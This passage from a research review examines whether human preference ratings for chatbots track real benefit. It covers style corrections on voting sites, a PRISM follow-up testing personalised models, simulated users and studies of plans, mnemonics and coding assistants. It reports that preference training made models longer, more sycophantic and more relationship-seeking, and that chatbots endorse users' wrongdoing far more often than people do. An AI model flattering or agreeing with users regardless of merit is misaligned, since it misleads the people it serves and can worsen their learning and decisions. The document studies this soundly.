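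In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) studied the correction using 137,293 votes from Compar:IA, a similar website run by the French government. When they controlled only for formatting, one standard deviation more bold text raised the odds of winning by 19%, enough to raise a 50% win rate to 54%. When they also controlled for length, vocabulary and sentence structure, the figure for bold text fell to 11%. Length raised the odds by 8%.

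These numbers are hard to interpret separately because long answers also tend to contain more lists and bold text. If two features nearly always occur together, the votes can't show which one people liked, and the weight on each depends on which other features are in the formula. The total correction can still be large. With all the features included, 36 of 116 models moved at least ten places, and gpt-oss-120b, one of OpenAI's open models, fell 48.

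Correcting for style may remove real quality along with the bias, because a longer answer may be more complete and a bold heading can help a reader find what she needs. So voters didn't necessarily overrate a model that ranks lower after the correction. Zilinskas and colleagues compared the rankings with external benchmarks and found no evidence that the corrected ones measured capability better. They recommend publishing both rankings so that readers can see how much the results depend on style.

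A company could apply the same idea in training by subtracting the estimated value of length from the reward. This would discourage padding, but every user would get a correction based on average taste. Users who want detail would lose some of it, and users who prefer short answers might still get longer ones than they want, because the correction removes the average reward for length without adding a preference for brevity. The correction would also be the same for a question that needs three paragraphs and one that needs a single word, unless the company estimated it separately for each kind of request.

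Whether to correct for length depends on why people choose longer answers. Fradkin and colleagues estimate that length helps an answer win even against an equally accurate one, so accuracy can't be the whole reason. The extra text might contain useful explanations or just look thorough, and the votes don't show whether anyone used it.

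## An experiment with the people whose ratings trained the model

Stored ratings can't show whether people would prefer a model trained on those ratings, because the raters never saw such a model. Kirk and colleagues trained several models on the PRISM ratings. In September 2025, almost two years after the original study, they invited its 1,500 participants back to judge the models, and 530 returned. Those who returned came from 52 countries, though about two in five were from the UK or the US. They earned £12 an hour and took 52 minutes on average.

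### The models and the conversations

Each participant compared four models. The starting point was Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small model from Meta with 8 billion parameters.

- The generic model was Llama as Meta released it, which already included Meta's own preference training.
- The pooled model had further training with DPO on everyone's PRISM ratings.
- The personalised model had further training with P-DPO on the same ratings and received the participant's own user embedding.
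- The prompted model had no training on PRISM ratings but received information about the participant in its prompt. Kirk and colleagues randomly gave each participant a version with 8 or 70 billion parameters. Its prompt contained either demographic details alone or also the participant's own description of how an AI should behave and a profile written by GPT-4o.

Participants held four rounds of conversations in random order. Three repeated the original study's instructions: any topic, the participant's values and a controversial subject. The other, on emotional wellbeing, was new, so it tested whether the training carried over to a kind of conversation the ratings hadn't covered.

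In each round, the participant wrote one opening message and saw four models' answers side by side, labelled only with letters. The order of the models changed between rounds. The participant picked the answer they liked most and, separately, the one that felt most personalised. They then kept talking with all four models for at least two minutes, usually about five turns, dividing their time among them as they chose.

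Afterwards, participants ranked the models and scored each one on three sliders from 0 to 100: how much they liked the conversation, how engaging it was, and how likely it was that the model knew their preferences. They also stated the most they would pay for a weekly subscription to each model, up to $10. The researchers also recorded two behavioural signals: which model each participant wrote to first after reading the opening answers, and how much the participant wrote to each model.

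The payment question used a procedure that rewards honesty. The instructions said that the researchers would pick one model at random and compare the participant's bid with the cost of providing it. Participants who bid at least that cost would get the subscription at cost, and the rest would get nothing. Participants could therefore miss a subscription they wanted by bidding below their true maximum, or overpay by bidding above it. They learned at the end that no subscriptions existed.

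### Training on ratings against prompting

| Measure | Personalised | Pooled | Generic | Prompted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First choice among the opening answers | 31.8% | 28.5% | 22.0% | 17.7% |
| Odds of being ranked first, relative to generic | 1.70 | 1.60 | 1 | 0.80 |
| Preference slider, relative to generic | +5.78 | +4.33 | 0 | −3.61 |
| Weekly payment, relative to generic | +$0.43 | +$0.33 | 0 | −$0.22 |
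| Odds of getting the participant's next message first, relative to generic | 1.14 | 1.06 | 1 | 1.11 |

Both models trained on PRISM ratings beat the generic model on every explicit measure. People had given those ratings two years earlier, to answers from other models, so this is good evidence that the ratings reflected lasting preferences. The advantage was about as large in conversations about wellbeing as in the others.

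But the advantage was modest. The pooled model ranked above the generic one in 58% of pairs, and the personalised model in 59%. Slider scores still varied by about 22 points (one standard deviation) after Kirk and colleagues accounted for the participant, the topic, the model and technical errors. The average bid was $2.96, so an extra $0.43 is noticeable but not large.

The prompted model did worse than the generic one, but this doesn't show that telling a chatbot about its user makes its answers worse. Its opening answers were shorter, averaging 262 characters against 306. After controlling for length, participants chose it first and ranked it first about as often as the generic model, though it still scored 2 points lower on the slider. The researchers had not optimised the prompts, and they expect prompting to work better with the much larger models that companies deploy. But participants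 scored the 70-billion-parameter version 6 points below the 8-billion one. All the models had instructions to answer in around 50 words, which may have limited how much better a more capable model could do.

Participants also couldn't tell which models had information about them. Compared with the generic model, they judged the prompted model, which had their personal details, 3.9 points less likely to have information about their preferences, and the pooled model, which had no information about them, 5.5 points more likely. In 79% of rounds, the opening answer that felt most personalised was also the one they liked most. A company that asks users whether an answer feels personal may therefore mostly learn whether they like it.

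### What the personal embedding added

The personalised model scored 1.46 points above the pooled one on the preference slider. Kirk and colleagues calculated p-values to judge whether such differences could be due to chance. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the two models were equally good. They corrected these values for the number of comparisons, because a study that makes many comparisons will find some differences by luck. The usual threshold for statistical significance is 0.05.

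| Measure | Personalised minus pooled | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Slider for how engaging the model was | 1.77 points | 0.018 |
| Slider for preference | 1.46 points | 0.035 |
| Slider for how personalised it felt | 1.45 points | 0.040 |
| Weekly payment | $0.10 | 0.052 |
| First choice | 3.3 percentage points | 0.054 |
| Messages sent | 0.06 | 0.121 |
| Characters sent | 7 | 0.121 |
| Ranked first | Odds of 1.70 against 1.60 | 0.309 |
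| Next message sent first | Odds of 1.14 against 1.06 | 0.357 |

Only the three sliders pass the threshold, and the correction was lenient. It grouped these comparisons with others against the prompted model, many of which were highly significant, and this type of correction becomes less strict when many results in a group are significant. Adding the choice and the ranking for feeling personalised, and the share of bids above zero, brings the number of comparisons between the personalised and pooled models to twelve. Correcting those twelve together leaves no adjusted p-value below 0.077. All twelve favour the personalised model, but they are far from independent because they come from the same people and conversations.

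Technical errors make the gap still less certain. In 6.7% of conversations a model failed to produce an answer at some point, and a failure on the first turn lowered its rating by about 56 points on the slider. The pooled model failed most often. The 1.46-point gap is statistically adjusted for these failures. When the researchers instead removed the affected conversations, the gap was 0.9 points. It fell to 0.7 when they removed every round with a failure and to 0.4 when they removed every participant who had encountered one. Both models kept their advantage over the generic one in all of these checks.

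In the rankings, the personalised model beat the pooled one in 51% of pairs (95% confidence interval 49% to 53%). This fits the stored ratings, where information about the individual added little to predictions. Some people's tastes may also have changed in two years. The pooled model had learned from the same people's ratings, and Kirk and colleagues suggest it may already have adapted to them if they came back to the same topics and wrote in the same style.

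The experiment also doesn't show whether the personal part of the embedding caused the small gain, because P-DPO changes the training in other ways and nobody tried a version adapted to someone else. PReF's trial with volunteers also lacked that comparison.

### Longer, more specific and more agreeable answers

Training on ratings made answers longer. Both trained models averaged 355 characters in their opening answers, about ten words over the limit in their instructions, while the generic model stayed close to it. Kirk and colleagues estimated each model's advantage again with length held fixed to see how much the extra length contributed.

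| Measure | Model | Advantage over generic | With length held fixed | Share accounted for by length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First choice (odds) | Personalised | 1.46 | 1.14 | 65% |
| First choice (odds) | Pooled | 1.31 | 1.02 | 93% |
| Ranked first (odds) | Personalised | 1.70 | 1.19 | 67% |
| Ranked first (odds) | Pooled | 1.60 | 1.19 | 63% |
| Preference slider (points) | Personalised | 5.78 | 3.26 | 44% |
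| Preference slider (points) | Pooled | 4.33 | 2.54 | 41% |

(For the odds, the last column uses their logarithms.) The figures for first choice are the easiest to interpret, because the participant had seen only one answer from each model. The rankings and sliders came after whole conversations. People may write more to a model they already like, which makes its side of the conversation longer too. If so, holding length fixed removes some of the model's real advantage. As with the original ratings, a longer answer may also say more.

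Kirk and colleagues take the personalised model's remaining advantage as a sign that the embeddings captured tastes beyond length. The first choices give this some support, but when length is held fixed, the two trained models have the same odds of being ranked first, and the gap on the slider halves to 0.7 points.

The team also had GPT-5.4 grade the models' side of each conversation from 1 to 10 for sycophancy, relationship-seeking (acting like a friend, for example by claiming shared experiences), specificity (concrete, tailored detail) and opinionatedness (taking clear positions). They compared the two trained models with the generic and prompted ones, then estimated how much each trait added to the preference slider with the other traits and length held constant.

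| Feature | Change with training | Slider points per unit | Change multiplied by points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity | +0.46 | 4.88 | 2.2 |
| Length (in hundreds of characters) | +2.97 | 0.64 | 1.9 |
| Sycophancy | +0.50 | 2.25 | 1.1 |
| Relationship-seeking | +0.63 | 1.11 | 0.7 |
| Opinionatedness | −0.11 | 0.06 | 0.0 |

The products add up to 6.0 points. The trained models scored about 6.9 points higher than the other two on average, so these features could account for most of the difference. Specificity contributed the most, and sycophancy and relationship-seeking together contributed nearly as much. Participants rewarded some qualities that most people would call improvements and some that may not be good for them in the long run.

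This calculation assumes that the traits caused the higher scores, but users who already liked a model may also have made it more agreeable. In conversations with the trained models, more sycophantic messages from users tended to bring more sycophantic replies. The first choices avoid this problem. In those choices, with length held fixed, each extra point of specificity raised the odds of being chosen by 28% and each extra point of sycophancy raised them by 10%, while relationship-seeking had no clear effect.

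The sycophancy was also mostly mild, with an average grade of 3.1 for the personalised model. GPT-5.4 gave similar grades when it scored the same conversation again, but this shows only that its grading was consistent. People might still disagree about which answers were sycophantic.

Training on the original ratings made the models more sycophantic, even though Chen and colleagues had found almost no reward in those ratings for phrases of praise or validation. One explanation is that phrase counts miss much sycophancy. GPT-5.4's instructions also covered excessive agreement and avoiding disagreement, which can occur without any particular phrase.

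Two minutes of conversation can't show whether people would still like these traits after a month. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, had 992 people seek advice from a language model every day for five days, with or without personalisation. Several changes in how people interacted with the AI came mainly from repeated exposure, whether or not the model was personalised. People's reactions to a first conversation may therefore be a poor guide to how they would react with regular use, even if the model never adapts to them.

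### Disagreement among the measures

A participant's preference slider and bids put the same model on top in 72% of cases. Both are opinions about a conversation that had just ended, so they should agree often. But when Kirk and colleagues ranked the models by each participant's slider scores and compared the result with the participant's own ranking of the same conversations, the top model matched only 69% of the time. Participants had only answered more questions in between. Many evidently had no firm favourite, and a company that collects a single rating from them will record a preference that a second question might reverse.

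The bids are also weaker evidence because some participants misunderstood the procedure. Practice questions asked what a buyer would pay, and participants bid about 50 cents less for each one they answered correctly. But the differences between models stayed the same when the team accounted for this, so the misunderstanding raised bids in general without favouring any model.

Explicit measures and behavioural signals agreed on the top model only about 30% to 39% of the time, compared with 25% for picking at random. Training a model on how much people wrote to it would therefore have taught it something quite different from training it on their ratings. But the experiment probably understates how informative behaviour can be. Participants were told to talk to every model enough to form an opinion, so they couldn't abandon one they disliked. A user at home can close the chat and never return,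 which is a much clearer signal. Writing to a model first may also express curiosity or a wish to correct it.

### Old priorities and new methods

The researchers also showed participants their own 2023 descriptions of an ideal AI. Although the share who used language models every day had risen from 5% to 32%, 92% agreed that their description still represented their preferences. When invited to edit it, 47% did, mostly making small changes. These edits are a useful second check, because many people readily endorse their own words. The only theme that became clearly more common was a wish for personalised guidance, which rose from 42% to 50% of participants.

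People's stated priorities can therefore be stable but of little use for predicting which answers they will like. This stability makes it less likely that the prompted model did badly because its information was out of date. A description can also stay accurate but lack the details a model needs. The retired man who praised teamwork in 2023 could have agreed with every word two years later, but a chatbot still couldn't have used his description to work out how long its answers to him should be.

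Participants also rated six ways of personalising an AI on how useful they would be, how comfortable participants would feel with them, and how much control they would leave participants. Methods based on what people deliberately tell the system, either in written instructions or in ratings, averaged 74 out of 100. Methods based on information the system gathers or infers averaged 53.

| Source of personalisation | Average acceptability (0–100) |
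|---|---|
| Written instructions | 76 |
| Ratings of answers | 73 |
| Full chat history | 64 |
| Demographic details | 61 |
| Psychological characteristics, such as mood | 50 |
| Facial expressions and eye movements, through a camera | 36 |

Much of the gap between the two groups comes from the last two methods. Chat history, which many chatbots already use, was only 9 points less acceptable than ratings. People found it useful but were less comfortable with it and felt it gave them less control. Participants had also just spent most of an hour giving ratings for pay, which may have made ratings seem more natural to them than to an ordinary user.

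### Simulated users as judges

Most tests of personalisation have used language models in place of users, so Kirk and colleagues repeated their experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant. GPT-4o received the participant's demographic details, their description of an ideal AI and what they had written about their values. In one version, it read the participant's real conversations and ranked the four models. In the other, it held its own conversations with the models before ranking them.

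| Judge | Same top model as the participant's ranking |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 25% |
| GPT-4o, after its own conversations | 32% |
| GPT-4o, reading the participant's conversations | 40% |
| The participant's own slider scores | 69% |

The 69% is a demanding standard, especially for the version of GPT-4o that held its own conversations. Participants gave their slider scores minutes after the ranking and about the same conversations, while this version judged different ones. A person who repeated the whole experiment a week later might also fall well short of 69%. Different conversations can't explain the other version's shortfall, since it read exactly what the participant had read.

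The simulated users did much better at judging the models overall. Across all participants, the model strengths estimated from simulated and human rankings correlated at 0.98 or higher. This correlation is based on only four models, but the simulations identified the two trained models as the best. They differed on which of the two came first, as GPT-4o ranked the personalised model higher after its own conversations and the pooled model higher when it read the participants' conversations.

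Some of the simulators' errors were unrelated to taste. After its own conversations, GPT-4o ranked the model listed first as the best 45% of the time and the one listed last 7% of the time, while people chose among the four positions almost evenly. Simulated users tended to discuss topics such as remote work or a universal basic income, and only real people brought up subjects such as abortion or recent news. GPT-4o also wrote polished messages and praised the assistant far more than people did, with an average sycophancy grade of 3.4, compared with 1.2 for people.

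These habits also changed the models' behaviour. Their answers to simulated users were more sycophantic, more specific and much more opinionated than their answers to people. The trained models tended to become more agreeable in their next reply when a real user became more agreeable, but slightly less agreeable when a simulated user did. A company that tested for sycophancy only with simulated users could therefore miss the models' tendency to grow more agreeable along with real users.

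Other comparisons of real and simulated judges have found similar problems. In *Distorted Perspectives of LLM-Simulated Preferences* (2026), language models predicted people's preferences in 78 design tasks and matched their most popular option in 53% of them. The simulated choices were usually spread more evenly across the options than people's real choices.

In *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, Gröner and Chiou (2026) tested two methods that learn a user's style from their edits to summaries. With GPT-4o as the user, both methods beat an unpersonalised system after a single edit. With 30 people, one method showed no improvement over ten summaries. The other improved, but the researchers hesitated to credit the method because its eight users had mostly just deleted sentences and showed signs of fatigue. The human groups were small, and the team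 had excluded more than half of those who finished, so the study is weak evidence about which method is better. It does show that a method can look more dependable with simulated users than with people.

With only the learned embeddings, P-DPO beat a pooled model 65% of the time in the larger GPT-4o test in *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback*, but only 51% of the time when the returning participants judged. This difference may have as much to do with how the tests were set up as with who judged them. The earlier test counted a tie as a win for both sides, which raises the percentage, and its conversations came from the same period as the training data. GPT-4o's judgments in the new experiment didn't show a large advantage for personalisation either.

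Simulated users thus seem good enough for a first check of whether one model is better than another on average. Testing a personalisation method takes more than comparing averages, because the method has to give each person answers that suit her better than they would suit someone else, and GPT-4o predicted individual choices poorly. VPL, PLUS and P-TTT have so far succeeded only with simulated users, so they are candidates for a trial like this one.

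GPT-4o with a short profile is also a simple simulator by current standards. *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) describes a simulator that uses examples of a person's past judgements, their explanations and records of how they used the interface. It predicts whether the person has a preference before predicting which answer they prefer, so it doesn't have to choose a favourite when the person has none. But it needs judgements from each person it imitates, so researchers still have to collect ratings from real people first.

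## Whether the preferred answer helps with the task

The returning PRISM participants said which conversations they liked, but none had a task with a result that could be checked. To find out whether people prefer the answers that help them, researchers have to record both a preference and a result, and control which answer each person uses. Balepur, Shu and colleagues (2025) did this with plans for solving problems in *A Good Plan is Hard to Find*.

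### Plans for maths and trivia questions

The team recruited 126 people from university courses and online forums to work on 150 multi-step maths problems and 150 multi-step trivia questions. Language models had written two plans for each question, describing what to work out at each step without giving any answers. Participants read both plans and chose the one they thought would help them answer more accurately and quickly. The software then gave them one of the two at random, whatever they had chosen. They followed it one step at a time, using a calculator for maths or a web search for trivia, and had three minutes to answer. The team collected 5,584 comparisons and 4,388 attempts.

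Nobody could attempt the same question afresh with both plans, so the team had to allow for differences in skill between the people who used each one. They did this with item response theory, a method from educational testing. It models the chance that person $j$ succeeds with a particular question and plan $i$ as

$$P(\text{correct}) = \sigma\big(\gamma_i(\theta_j - \beta_i)\big),$$

where $\theta_j$ is the person's skill, $\beta_i$ is the difficulty and $\gamma_i$ is how strongly success depends on skill. A similar equation covers the time people took when they answered correctly. Both plans in a pair are for the same question, so the plan with the lower $\beta$ is the more helpful one.

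The team then checked how often different judges picked the more helpful plan.

| Judge | Maths | Trivia |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of participants | 52% | 56% |
| GPT-4o, asked which plan would help people more | 59% | 56% |
| GPT-4o, by how well it did when following each plan itself | 57% | 63% |
| Six reward models | 51% to 60% | 51% to 53% |

With 150 questions in each column, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points, so the participants' choices can't be distinguished from coin tosses. The published figures imply that most participants favoured the more helpful plan for 152 questions and the less helpful one for 129, with 19 ties. Balepur and colleagues got similar results when they defined helpfulness by accuracy alone or by time alone. The reward models mostly matched people's preferences more closely than what helped them, as expected of models trained largely on preferences.

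These percentages probably understate how well people can judge, because only eight or nine people followed each plan on average. If one plan leads 80% of people to the right answer and the other 70%, the better plan would have the higher success rate only about two-thirds of the time in samples this small. The adjustment for skill and the data on speed reduce this noise, but even a perfect judge would have scored well below 100%. The better plan was still partly predictable, at least in trivia, where GPT-4o's own success with the plans predicted it correctly 63% of the time.

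### Using the plan one rejected

The majority might be wrong about a plan even if each person knows which plan works better for her. Suppose half of people succeed 90% of the time with plan A and 60% with plan B, and the reverse is true for the other half. If everyone chooses the plan that suits her, the votes split evenly and the plans look equally helpful. Training on pooled ratings would then fail, but a personalised model could serve everyone well.

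Because the software assigned plans at random, the team could test this. Let $Y_i(p)$ be the result that person $i$ would get with plan $p$, and let $c_i$ be the plan she chose and $r_i$ the one she rejected. The assignment is unrelated to her skill or her choice, so

$$\text{average result with the chosen plan} - \text{average result with the rejected plan} = \mathbb{E}\big[Y_i(c_i) - Y_i(r_i)\big].$$

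The right-hand side is the average benefit of getting one's own choice, which would be 30 percentage points in the invented example. If people had all used the plans they chose, nobody could have calculated this benefit, because there would be no results for the plans they rejected.

Participants did about as well with the plan they had rejected as with the one they had preferred, and the team rarely found a difference in accuracy or speed. This is strong evidence against the idea that people know which plan suits them, though it doesn't rule out a small benefit from getting the preferred plan. Participants had also read both plans before starting, so someone who got the rejected plan could still use an idea from the preferred one. They could also skip a question or write their own plan, so the comparison may leave out some of those who most disliked the plan they got.

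A third of the participants worked without comparing plans first. The team set up this group to see whether letting people switch plans midway would reveal which plan was more helpful, but few switched. Those who kept the plan they got were about as accurate and fast as the main group. This is some evidence against the possibility that choosing first changed how people worked, for example by making them think harder about the question.

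### What made a plan look helpful

Balepur and colleagues measured five features of each plan, such as the number of steps and how many words it shared with the question. These features explained 12% of the variation in people's preferences for maths plans and 14% for trivia plans. They explained none of the variation in how much the maths plans helped, and 5% for the trivia plans. People liked short plans in both subjects. In maths they also liked plans with repetitive wording, which may look well organised, and in trivia they liked plans that repeated words from the question.

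The preference for short plans was sometimes right, since shorter trivia plans did help more. In the PRISM ratings, by contrast, longer answers scored higher. A likely reason for the difference is that each extra step in a plan is work for the reader, while a longer answer can look as if the chatbot has done more of the work.

The team also read the 129 questions on which most people had preferred the less helpful plan. Some plans had flaws that people could see only by using them. One trivia question asked about the country where the sport played by the Auckland Aces originated. People preferred a plan that looked this up in a single search, but when a participant tried it, the search led to an irrelevant page. The other plan split the question into two smaller searches, and everyone who used it got the answer.

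One maths problem gave a basketball player's points over 15 games and asked how many three-pointers she averaged. Most people preferred to work out the season's total from three-pointers and divide at the end, apparently because the method was familiar. Only 30% of those who used this plan got the right answer first time, compared with everyone who started by working out the points per game. Both methods are correct, but the popular one involves larger numbers. In a separate sample of 100 failed attempts by people and GPT-4o, most errors came from carrying out a correct step badly. Checking that a plan is correct therefore doesn't show that people can use it.

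### Vocabulary mnemonics and a combined signal

Some of the same researchers had found a similar gap a year earlier, when they trained a model called SMART to write mnemonics for difficult English words. A typical one links "benevolent" to "benefit", because a boss who gives employees benefits is kind. In *A SMART Mnemonic Sounds like "Glue Tonic"* (2024), 45 students used a flashcard app for three months. A student who got a word wrong saw one of two mnemonics for it and rated it from 1 to 5. After getting the word right, she saw both and chose the one she thought would help her learn best. The app also counted how many attempts she needed.

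In pairs where both ratings and choices had a clear winner, students rated higher and chose the same mnemonic 68% of the time. But the higher-rated mnemonic led to faster learning in only 51% of 73 pairs, and the chosen one in 41% of 59 pairs. Both results are compatible with chance. The correlation between a student's rating and the number of attempts she needed was −0.06, but it would have been strongly negative if students were good at judging which mnemonics helped them. However, differences in difficulty between words could hide a modest relationship. The app also measured learning within a study session, not what students remembered for an exam.

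The SMART team treated liking and learning as equally valuable and combined them. Their statistical model gives each mnemonic a hidden effectiveness $h$ between 0 and 1, which influences the ratings, the choices and the number of attempts. For choices between mnemonics A and B, it assumes

$$P(\text{choose A}) = \frac{p_A}{p_A + p_B + \tau}, \qquad p_A = \sigma(a\,h_A + b),$$

where $\tau$ allows for ties. The probability that a student needs $t$ attempts with A is

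$$P(t) = (1-q_A)^{t-1} q_A, \qquad q_A = \sigma(a' h_A + b'),$$

so $q_A$ is her chance of success on each attempt. Fitting the model to all the data gives an estimate of $h$ for every mnemonic. The team then trained SMART with DPO, treating the mnemonic with the higher $h$ as the preferred one.

The combined signal broke 117 ties in students' choices and supplied 12 missing labels. GPT-4 rated the mnemonics of the model trained with this extra data higher 28% of the time and those of a model trained only on students' choices higher 18% of the time, with ties in the rest. But GPT-4 was rating quality, and nobody tested whether students learned faster with the new mnemonics. A single number for effectiveness also can't show that students enjoy a mnemonic but learn little from it, which is when the two signals disagree.

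Training on learning speed alone could produce bizarre or offensive mnemonics, which the team warns may also be easy to remember. They kept the ratings partly to avoid this.

### Programmers and code suggestions

*The RealHumanEval* (Mozannar, Chen and colleagues, 2024) studied 243 programmers, mostly students, who worked on short coding tasks for 35 minutes. Some had no AI, and the others used one of seven language models, either in a chat window or through autocomplete, which suggests code as the programmer types. The researchers assigned people at random, except for a GPT-4o group they added later. Programmers without AI took an average of 400 seconds per task.

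| Model | Change in time per task | Autocomplete suggestions accepted | Chat replies from which people copied code |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7b | +10 seconds | 9% | 29% |
| CodeLlama-34b | −64 seconds | 5% | 27% |
| GPT-3.5 | −78 seconds | 15% | 35% |

CodeLlama-34b appeared to save people time, but they used its suggestions least. They rated its helpfulness 3.3 out of 10, compared with 4.2 for the smaller CodeLlama-7b. More than half of the comments on its autocomplete were complaints that it missed the context, and its chat replies took about 10 seconds instead of 5. A company training on accepted suggestions might have concluded that the smaller model was better.

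Mozannar and colleagues conclude that programmers' preferences don't correlate with their performance, but the evidence for this is limited. GPT-3.5 came first on every measure in the table, so preference and performance disagree only about the two CodeLlama models, and the difference between those models' acceptance rates could easily be due to chance (p = 0.19). Only GPT-3.5 saved a statistically significant amount of time compared with no AI, and no model significantly changed how many tasks people completed.

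The study also suggests that whether programmers keep the code is a better behavioural signal than whether they accept it. Programmers often accept a suggestion just to read it properly and then delete it. When the team checked up to a minute after acceptance, code from CodeLlama-34b and GPT-3.5 was still there more often than code from CodeLlama-7b, which matches the differences in time.

### Newer assistants and misplaced confidence

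Current assistants can write whole programs, so users can finish a task without understanding the result. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students build a small web game. Half used an agent based on GPT-4.1 that edited their files directly. The others used a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. The agent's users finished faster and met more of the requirements, but scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower on questions about their own code. When everyone then had to extend their game without the agent, the agent's users did only slightly better, although they had started from better code.

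The agent's users knew that they understood less and still preferred it, but in other experiments people didn't notice the problem. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) had 24 students repair two faulty machine learning programs, one with a chatbot that corrected their misconceptions and one with a chatbot that went along with them. Students achieved on average 49% of the possible improvement with the correcting chatbot and 5% with the agreeable one. They rated the two as equally helpful, reliable and enjoyable, and 71% said they had noticed no difference. The researchers designed the experiment to bring out the contrast, by having students write down their theories before asking for help, and it was too small to detect slight differences in the ratings. But the gap in performance was large, and a company that compared only the ratings would have missed it.

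People can prefer an adviser with a pleasant manner even when its advice is worse. In *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?*, Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues (2025) had 64 people role-play investors with particular needs and discuss companies with a chatbot. Participants who compared two chatbot personalities preferred the extroverted one and trusted it more, although it gave worse advice. The team measured success by how closely participants' rankings of the companies matched an expert's, so the result is about finding suitable investments rather than making money. Participants might also have been more careful with their own savings.

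An answer can also make people too confident. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Smyth, 2024) reports that people overestimated the accuracy of language models' answers, and that longer explanations raised their confidence even when the answers were no more accurate. However, *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found no evidence that persuasive or story-like explanations made much difference to how well people's confidence matched their accuracy.

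Experienced users can also misjudge how much AI helps them. *Experienced software developers assumed AI would save them a chunk of time* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes an experiment by the research organisation METR with 16 experienced developers. They expected AI to speed them up, but their tasks took 19% longer with it. This was in early 2025, and the tools have improved. In a later experiment, METR (2026) estimated that tasks took 18% less time with AI for ten of the original developers and 4% less for 47 new ones. Neither reduction is statistically significant, but both estimates probably understate the benefit, because many developers withheld tasks that they didn't want to do without AI.

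Developers' own estimates are far higher. In a survey published in May, METR (2026) found that the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of how much AI had increased the value of their work, perhaps because they knew about the earlier result.

### Where liking and results agree

People's judgements are more accurate when they can see how well they have done. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), players of a board game with 64 discs finished with 27 discs on average when they had AI help and 22 when they didn't. The players with help correctly rated their own performance higher. But they couldn't see how many discs they would have had without the AI, or what they had learned. In later rounds without AI, the players who had been helped had no reliable advantage, and those who had done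 best with help tended to do worse. METR's developers also couldn't see how they would have done the same task without AI.

Students can also both like an assistant and learn from it when it is designed for learning. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) reports that 16 times as many students said the AI learning aids had improved their educational experience as said the opposite. Only 41% of the 4,898 students answered the survey, and these figures don't show whether those who learned most were also the most satisfied. But the students weren't simply asking for less work, since 23% of those who suggested improvements wanted harder and more varied practice questions.

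### Ease and enjoyment

A user may have good reasons to prefer an answer that doesn't improve her results. The students who preferred the coding agent weighed speed and ease against understanding. One asked, "What's the point of learning all this" if AI can do the building, which is a sensible question for someone making a website for fun. Some of METR's developers turned down work at $50 an hour because they didn't want to do it without AI, so they evidently valued the tools for more than the time saved.

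In emotional support, how the conversation feels to the person may be much of the benefit. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) compared people who got the conversation partner they had chosen, AI or human, with people who didn't. Among those who talked to the AI, people who had chosen it felt more empathy from it than people who had wanted a human, although its replies were no more empathetic by the study's measure. Getting the partner you chose can evidently make a conversation feel better without any change in what the chatbot writes.

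This defence works less well for the plans and mnemonics. The researchers asked which option would help people solve the question or learn the word, and people's answers hardly predicted which one did. Some may have picked the option they would rather use. If so, their choices are valid evidence of which option is easier to use, but a company that trained on them as evidence of helpfulness would be misreading them. The coding students' preferences also weren't fully informed, because they didn't know while using the agent that they would later have to extend the code without it.

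Balepur and colleagues accept that training only on measured success would be paternalistic, and compare it to telling people to eat their vegetables. They suggest using measured success to decide what help to give, and preferences to make that help more pleasant. This is reasonable when help can be made more pleasant without changing its substance, as when a good plan is worded more clearly. It doesn't settle cases such as the coding agent, where users come to understand their code through the effort they want to avoid.

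## Whether agreeable answers are good for the people who prefer them

A person who asks a chatbot about a quarrel with her sister often wants to know whether she was in the wrong, which researchers can't check the way they can check the answer to a maths problem. The reply can change what she thinks of her conduct, whether she apologises and whether she takes her next quarrel to a chatbot. To measure these effects, researchers have randomly assigned people to more or less agreeable chatbots.

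### How often chatbots take the user's side

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, began by measuring how often 11 language models endorsed what users said they had done or planned to do. The endorsement rate is the share of approving answers among those that explicitly approved or disapproved.

| Prompts | Number | People's endorsement rate | Models' average rate |
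|---|---|---|---|
| General requests for advice | 3,027 | 39% | About 87% |
| Reddit posts whose authors had been in the wrong, according to other users | 2,000 | 0% | 51% |
| Statements describing harmful acts, such as forging a signature | 6,560 | Not measured | 47% |

The paper's main result is that models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The 49% appears to be a gap in percentage points, not a relative increase. For general advice, the paper gives the models' lead as 48 and describes it as the difference from the human rate of 39%, so the models affirmed users' actions more than twice as often as people did. For the Reddit posts, the human rate is zero, so a relative increase can't be calculated. Stanford (2026), the university where most of the team works, says the 49% covers these two sets of prompts, and their gaps of 48 and 51 points average about 49.

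The Reddit comparison exaggerates the difference somewhat. The team selected posts that the community had condemned, so the human rate was zero by design and any other judge could only seem more lenient. Cheng and colleagues found similar results when they used crowdworkers' judgements instead. The rates also leave out most answers, since a typical model took an explicit position on only 885 of the 3,027 requests for advice. In a preprint with the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report that the pattern held when they counted the remaining answers in various ways. They tested the models between March and August 2025, so newer models may behave differently.

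### Advice about a quarrel

The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the US. In the first two, participants imagined they had written one of four Reddit posts about conflicts at home or with relatives. Reddit users had blamed the writer, but GPT-4o hadn't. Each participant read a reply that either approved of the writer's behaviour or criticised it.

In the third experiment, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with GPT-4o for eight rounds. The researchers had instructed the model to treat the participant's actions either as reasonable and morally acceptable or as unreasonable and morally unacceptable. Afterwards participants rated how right they had been, how good the replies were and how likely they were to use the AI again for similar questions. They also rated their willingness to repair the relationship, a measure that combined willingness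 to apologise, to do something to make things better and to change something about themselves.

The table shows how much higher or lower these ratings were, on a scale from 1 to 7, when the AI approved.

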